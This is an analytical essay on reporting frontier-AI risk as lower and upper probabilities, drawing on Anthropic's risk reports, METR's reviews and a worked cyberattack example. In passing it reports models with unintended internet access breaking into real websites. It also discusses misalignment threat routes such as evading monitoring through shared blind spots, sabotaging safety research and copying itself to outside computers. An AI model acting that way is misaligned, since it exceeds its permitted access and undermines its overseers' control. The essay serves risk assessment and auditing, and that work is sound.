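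In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi gives another reason for the August rating. Anthropic's detailed claims would support "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. An interval would let readers distinguish greater uncertainty from evidence of greater danger. Suppose the February rating meant a probability between 0 and 0.1%. A new rating of "low" could mean between 0 and 1% if only uncertainty had increased, or between 0.5% and 1% if there were evidence of greater danger.

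Critics object that a word such as "low" can also hide a hundredfold difference in risk. One reader may take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year and another a 1 in 10,000 chance. For a harm of a billion dollars, the expected loss is $10 million a year for the first reader and $100,000 for the second. The objection applies to auditors as well as developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control, has drawn the same criticism.

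A developer could assign a numerical band to each word it uses for a probability, such as 0.1% to 1% for "low". But a band chosen in advance does not show which probabilities the evidence allows. If the assessments implied an interval of 0.05% to 3%, it might not fit within any single band.

### Anthropic's chain of claims

The August report supports its rating for misaligned models with eight claims, shortened here:

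| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
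| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.

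Anthropic divides the expected harm into three parts, for known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

expected unmitigated harm = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

As thezvi points out, this is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Verbal ratings such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied. If each factor had a numerical upper limit, the product of the three limits would be a valid upper limit on the expected harm. This doesn't require assuming independence, because the second and third factors already concern cases in which misalignment occurs.

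The third factor is a fraction of harm, not of incidents. Suppose one of two equally likely incidents will occur, one causing a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 99, so the expected loss without safeguards is 50. Safeguards that stop only the smaller incident reduce the expected loss to 49.5. Using the fraction of incidents stopped would wrongly give 50 × 0.5 = 25. Evidence about how often monitoring catches misbehaviour is therefore of little use for estimating the third factor unless it covers the most harmful cases.

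Claim 3 shows how verbal claims can hide an assumption about dependence. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

- Earlier models suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The training of the models in question is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
- Given Anthropic's alignment tests, it is "unlikely".

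From these, Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means a probability of at most 20% and "somewhat unlikely" at most 40%. If all four arguments put limits on the same probability, together they imply only the lowest limit, 20%. To go lower, one has to assume that the arguments provide at least partly separate evidence. If each would move someone from even odds to its stated limit, and all four are independent, the odds become

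0.25 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.25 ≈ 0.028

which is a probability of about 2.7%.

The arguments are probably not independent. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities, because it relies on being able to see any signs of misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, in which case the four arguments are worthless and the probability returns to 50%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 2.7% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7.4%. The doubt about Claim 1 contributes 5 percentage points of that, so further evidence for the other arguments could not lower the total below 5%.

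Claim 5 raises a similar problem. Anthropic argues partly that a misaligned model would have to make several harmful attempts and monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring catches each attempt independently with probability 0.3, it catches at least one of ten with probability 0.97. If all ten exploit the same blind spot, the probability is only 0.3. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, and cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The example is good evidence that many opportunities to notice a problem can fail together, though it does not give a detection rate.

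thezvi also rejects Claim 6, on the grounds that unknown pervasive misalignment has by definition escaped detection, so the developer is unlikely to have limited its effects. This is a fair criticism of any estimate based on how well safeguards work in general. The relevant figure is how well they work when nobody has detected the problem.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments, sometimes with access to unpublished evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

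Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Suppose a developer asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, 19 answer "no", and one does not answer. As with the missing results discussed earlier, the missing answer could be "yes" or "no", so the share of the 20 who would say "yes" is between 0 and 5%. If the employees are a random sample of a much larger staff, the 19 answers alone give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 15% on the share of all staff who would say "yes". Both figures describe staff opinion and do not establish whether the model can do the work.

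METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Auditors could show this difference by publishing two intervals, one based only on the developer's evidence and one based on everything they know.

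In another review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. These judgments are consistent, because a conclusion may not depend on every claim offered in its support. It is rarely clear from words alone which claims it does depend on. In the three-ability example, the bounds of 0.02 and 0.10 on D remain valid even if the separate ranges for A, B and C are wrong.

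### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's section on automated research shows how much a verbal summary can leave out. Anthropic had set a threshold of progress at twice the pace seen before AI began to speed up research. According to SiliconANGLE, the company reported that it had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been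 more informative than "less than two".

The private statements imply that the probability that the true factor exceeds 2 is below 0.5, because the estimate is below 2 and is more likely too high than too low. "Plausible" suggests that this probability is not negligible, but sets no lower bound. Anthropic could have written "the probability that we have crossed the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.5" without contradicting anything it wrote privately, although the 0.1 is only an illustration. A reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed a probability close to zero.

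In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Crossing the threshold is closer to a capability event, while catastrophe is a risk event, so one rating for the whole section would not have conveyed both judgements.

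### Models that publish numbers

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the resulting damage. Human experts and language models acting as experts linked these quantities to scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. SaferAI then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the result.

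The result is a probability distribution, which gives a credible interval. The interval's width depends on how the simulation treats the connections between inputs. If a program draws the probabilities of A, B and C evenly from their original ranges and multiplies them, about 90% of the results for D lie between 0.03 and 0.05. The three ranges alone allow anything from 0 to 0.3. More draws would not bring the simulation any closer to those limits, because the program always multiplies the probabilities as if the abilities were independent.

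Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed Bayesian networks for setting cyber risk thresholds. A critic can challenge a particular missing arrow in such a network. The network's tables usually contain exact probabilities, so to publish lower and upper probabilities, the researchers would have to replace them with intervals, as in the credal networks described earlier.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about biological risk. The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. These figures correspond to P(R | not D) and P(R | D).

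If the probability of that capability were between 0.2 and 0.6, the medians would give a probability of the epidemic between 0.54% and 1.02%. This interval would be too narrow to summarize the evidence, because a median leaves out disagreement among experts. Using the range of their answers instead would widen the interval, but it might still exclude some reasonable probabilities.

Unlike ratings in words, these numerical methods let a reader who disagrees with one input change it and recalculate. But simulated ranges and spreads of opinion are not bounds implied by stated assessments. No AI developer appears to publish coherent lower and upper probabilities for a dangerous capability. The developers' documents that Kaur reviewed rarely gave even exact counts of harmful results.

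### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

European rules do not require such bounds either. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models.

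Developers may express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable form, and it may be quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include a matrix with a range of percentages for the probability and a range of euros for the damage, and a rating such as "moderate". A developer may therefore submit an interval but doesn't have to.

Under the Code, developers should also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and elicit capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could. Lower and upper probabilities would make the margin easier to check. If the acceptable probability is 1% and the upper probability is 0.6%, the margin is 0.4 percentage points. If a developer reports only a central estimate of 0.6%, readers cannot tell whether there is a margin.

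### An interval report for the three-ability example

A developer could publish an interval report with seven parts. The table shows each part for the hypothetical model with abilities A, B and C, based on the five judgements from earlier plus the details a real report would need.

| Part | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Event and period | D: on 1 December, this version of the model, with the listed tools and at most 100 million tokens per task, can find a software flaw (A), exploit it (B) and take control of a server (C) |
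| Assessments and evidence | Listed in the next table |
| Assumptions | None about dependence; elicitation revealed what a skilled attacker could achieve; D requires A, B and C |
| Bounds | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Certificates | Lower: the limit on C given A and B, with weight 1, and the lower limit on "A and B", with weight 0.5. Upper: the upper limit on "A and B", with weight 1 |
| Effect of each assumption | Interval recalculated without it |
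| Computation | Exact; all eight joint outcomes included |

The definition of D must specify the model version, tools and budget, because a later scaffold or a larger budget could change whether D is true. It should also set a standard of success, such as completing four attempts out of five. For the risk event R, the developer would need a separate report that names the harm, the period and the expected amount of use, and assesses P(R | D) and P(R | not D). Without that report, readers may mistake the 0.10 for a probability of harm.

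The developer should define D before testing. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and novel biological weapons. A developer can have good reasons for such a change, but thezvi expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a developer changes the definition of D, it should also publish the interval for the old definition, so readers can tell whether the model or the definition has changed.

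Each assessment needs its own line, with the evidence kept apart from the judgement that turns it into a probability:

| Assessment | Evidence | Judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2 to 0.3 | Partial tests of finding flaws | Whether the tasks resemble real software |
| B: 0.3 to 0.4 | Partial tests of exploiting known flaws | Whether longer runs would succeed |
| C: 0.4 to 0.5 | Partial tests on simulated servers | Whether real servers are harder |
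| "A and B": 0.04 to 0.10 | Tests that require both in one run | How far failed runs count against the ability |
| C, given A and B: at least 0.5 | Results for earlier models that had both | Whether the new model resembles them |

For every test, the developer should also report the exact numbers of trials and successes, the runs that reached their token limit and the tasks that nobody ran. Kaur's template for reporting harm rates already includes much of this. Where evaluators have measured a detection rate on reference models, they should report that too.

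If an assessment comes from a statistical method, its error rate belongs on the same line. Suppose each of the five assessments comes from a method that errs at most 5% of the time. By the sum of doubts, all five are correct at least 75% of the time. But the upper bound on D uses only the assessment of "A and B", so it holds at least 95% of the time, and the lower bound uses two assessments, so it holds at least 90% of the time. The certificates can therefore support more confidence in a bound than the full list of assessments would.

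### How much each assumption narrows the interval

To show how an assumption affects the interval, the developer recalculates the bounds without it. Readers who reject the assumption can use the new interval.

| Change to the example | Interval for D | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Drop the range for A, B or C | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Drop the lower limit on "A and B" | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
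| Drop the judgement about C, given A and B | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Drop the upper limit on "A and B" | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Allow a 5% chance that elicitation failed | 0.019 to 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Add independence | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.02 |

The upper limit on "A and B" narrows the interval most, by 0.20. The lower limit on "A and B" and the judgement about C raise the lower bound only when used together, which narrows the interval by 0.02. Crediting each with 0.02 and adding the two would count the same reduction twice.

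The elicitation row uses the contamination model. With probability 0.95 the assessments hold, and with probability 0.05 the evaluators know nothing about D. The upper bound becomes 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145, and the lower bound becomes 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The 5% is a judgement, so the developer should say what supports it, whether reference models or something else. If it were 20%, the upper bound would be 0.28.

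A developer that assumes independence should publish the wider interval as well, with its evidence for the assumption.

### What an auditor recomputes

An auditor can check both bounds in the example in a few minutes, using the certificates and the two distributions given earlier. The auditor can also rerun the linear program for each row of the table above.

An auditor with access to the test logs can recount successes, look for missing answers recorded as failures and recalculate any confidence bounds. METR found its miscounted survey response this way. If a report covers too many questions to compute the interval exactly, the developer should name the approximation method and state whether the published interval might be too wide or too narrow.

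Recomputing the interval cannot show that 0.5 is the right lower limit for C given A and B. An auditor who considers only 0.3 defensible can reduce the lower bound on D from 0.02 to 0.012, but another competent auditor may disagree about the input. Competent auditors may also disagree about whether the simulated servers were realistic and whether the model was trying to succeed, and recomputation cannot settle those questions either.

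The list of abilities is also a judgement. If a model might cause the same kind of attack by a route that does not need A, B and C, the assumption behind the 0.10 is false. Allowing a probability of up to 0.03 for other routes would raise the upper bound to 0.13. Anthropic's Claim 7 relies on a comparable assumption about eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. thezvi objects that showing these eight to be unlikely is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its defences with the eight in mind, so they are not a fair sample. An auditor can help by asking independent experts to propose other routes, but cannot prove that the list is complete.

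### Could the numbers give false authority?

A table of bounds and certificates can make a guess look scientific, which is a serious objection for AI because many of the inputs have little evidence behind them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as being at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and uncertainty about whether AI will suddenly speed up its own development makes it hard to bound the risk even over a few months.

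Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, therefore wants companies and outside researchers to produce more evidence before anyone concentrates on verification. That seems the right priority for risks of this kind. If experts cannot defend any upper limit below 1, they should publish the vacuous interval, 0 to 1, and explain what they do not know. Reporting a vague opinion as "0.02 to 0.10" would make it look better supported than it is.

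However, a rating in words depends on the same judgements and makes them harder to find. thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in its August report without changing its conclusions. If a developer reporting an interval concedes that its elicitation might have failed, it has to estimate the probability of failure and adjust the interval accordingly. It could still enter zero, but readers would see that and could replace it.

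Precise decimals can also mislead, because the inputs are seldom good enough to distinguish 0.145 from 0.15. A developer should round the published interval outwards, so that 0.019 to 0.145 becomes 0.01 to 0.15, and keep the unrounded figures for auditors. Rounding each end to the nearest value could exclude probabilities that the assessments allow.

### Intervals too wide to use

Developers may also object that honest intervals will often be too wide to guide decisions. A regulator who has to approve or block a release may prefer one number to an interval of 0 to 0.3.

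But a regulator who receives only the 0.04 figure, which assumes independence, may approve a release that the evidence does not justify. The table of assumptions also helps the regulator decide which further tests to ask for.

A wide interval is less useful when no practical test would narrow it, as can happen with harm rates below Kaur's boundary. The developer should then report this, and decision-makers can use safeguards or a more limited release. They may still want a central estimate for planning. The developer can report one alongside the interval, but not instead of it, and should explain the extra assumptions behind it.

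### Keeping sensitive details private

An interval report that reveals too much about the tests could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic redacts information that could increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive material, from public versions of its risk reports. These aims are reasonable, but redaction can leave readers with only the conclusion.

This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how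 to combine it. Outsiders therefore could not easily judge whether METR had interpreted it well.

An interval report can separate the figures needed for the calculation from the evidence behind them. To check the upper bound of 0.10, a reader needs to know the upper limit on "A and B", but not which flaws the model found or how it exploited them. An auditor with access to the tests can publish an opinion on whether that limit is justified. Readers can then check the calculation themselves, but they have to trust the auditor about the limit.

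Some figures are sensitive. For example, attackers might learn from the assessment of C given A and B which step is hardest for a model. The developer can leave that assessment out and publish the interval that follows from the rest, which is 0 to 0.10. If it also withholds the range for "A and B", the interval becomes 0 to 0.3. Both intervals are valid, though less informative than one that uses every assessment, and the public can check them against the published figures. The developer may also publish the narrower interval if it labels it as based on private assessments.

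*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed it, though METR made small changes to the wording and method in response to comments. The reviewers had read only the internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. For its later assessment of Anthropic's research pace, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An auditor of an interval report should have at least that right, because if auditors may not mention a veto, the public could see only the favourable reviews.
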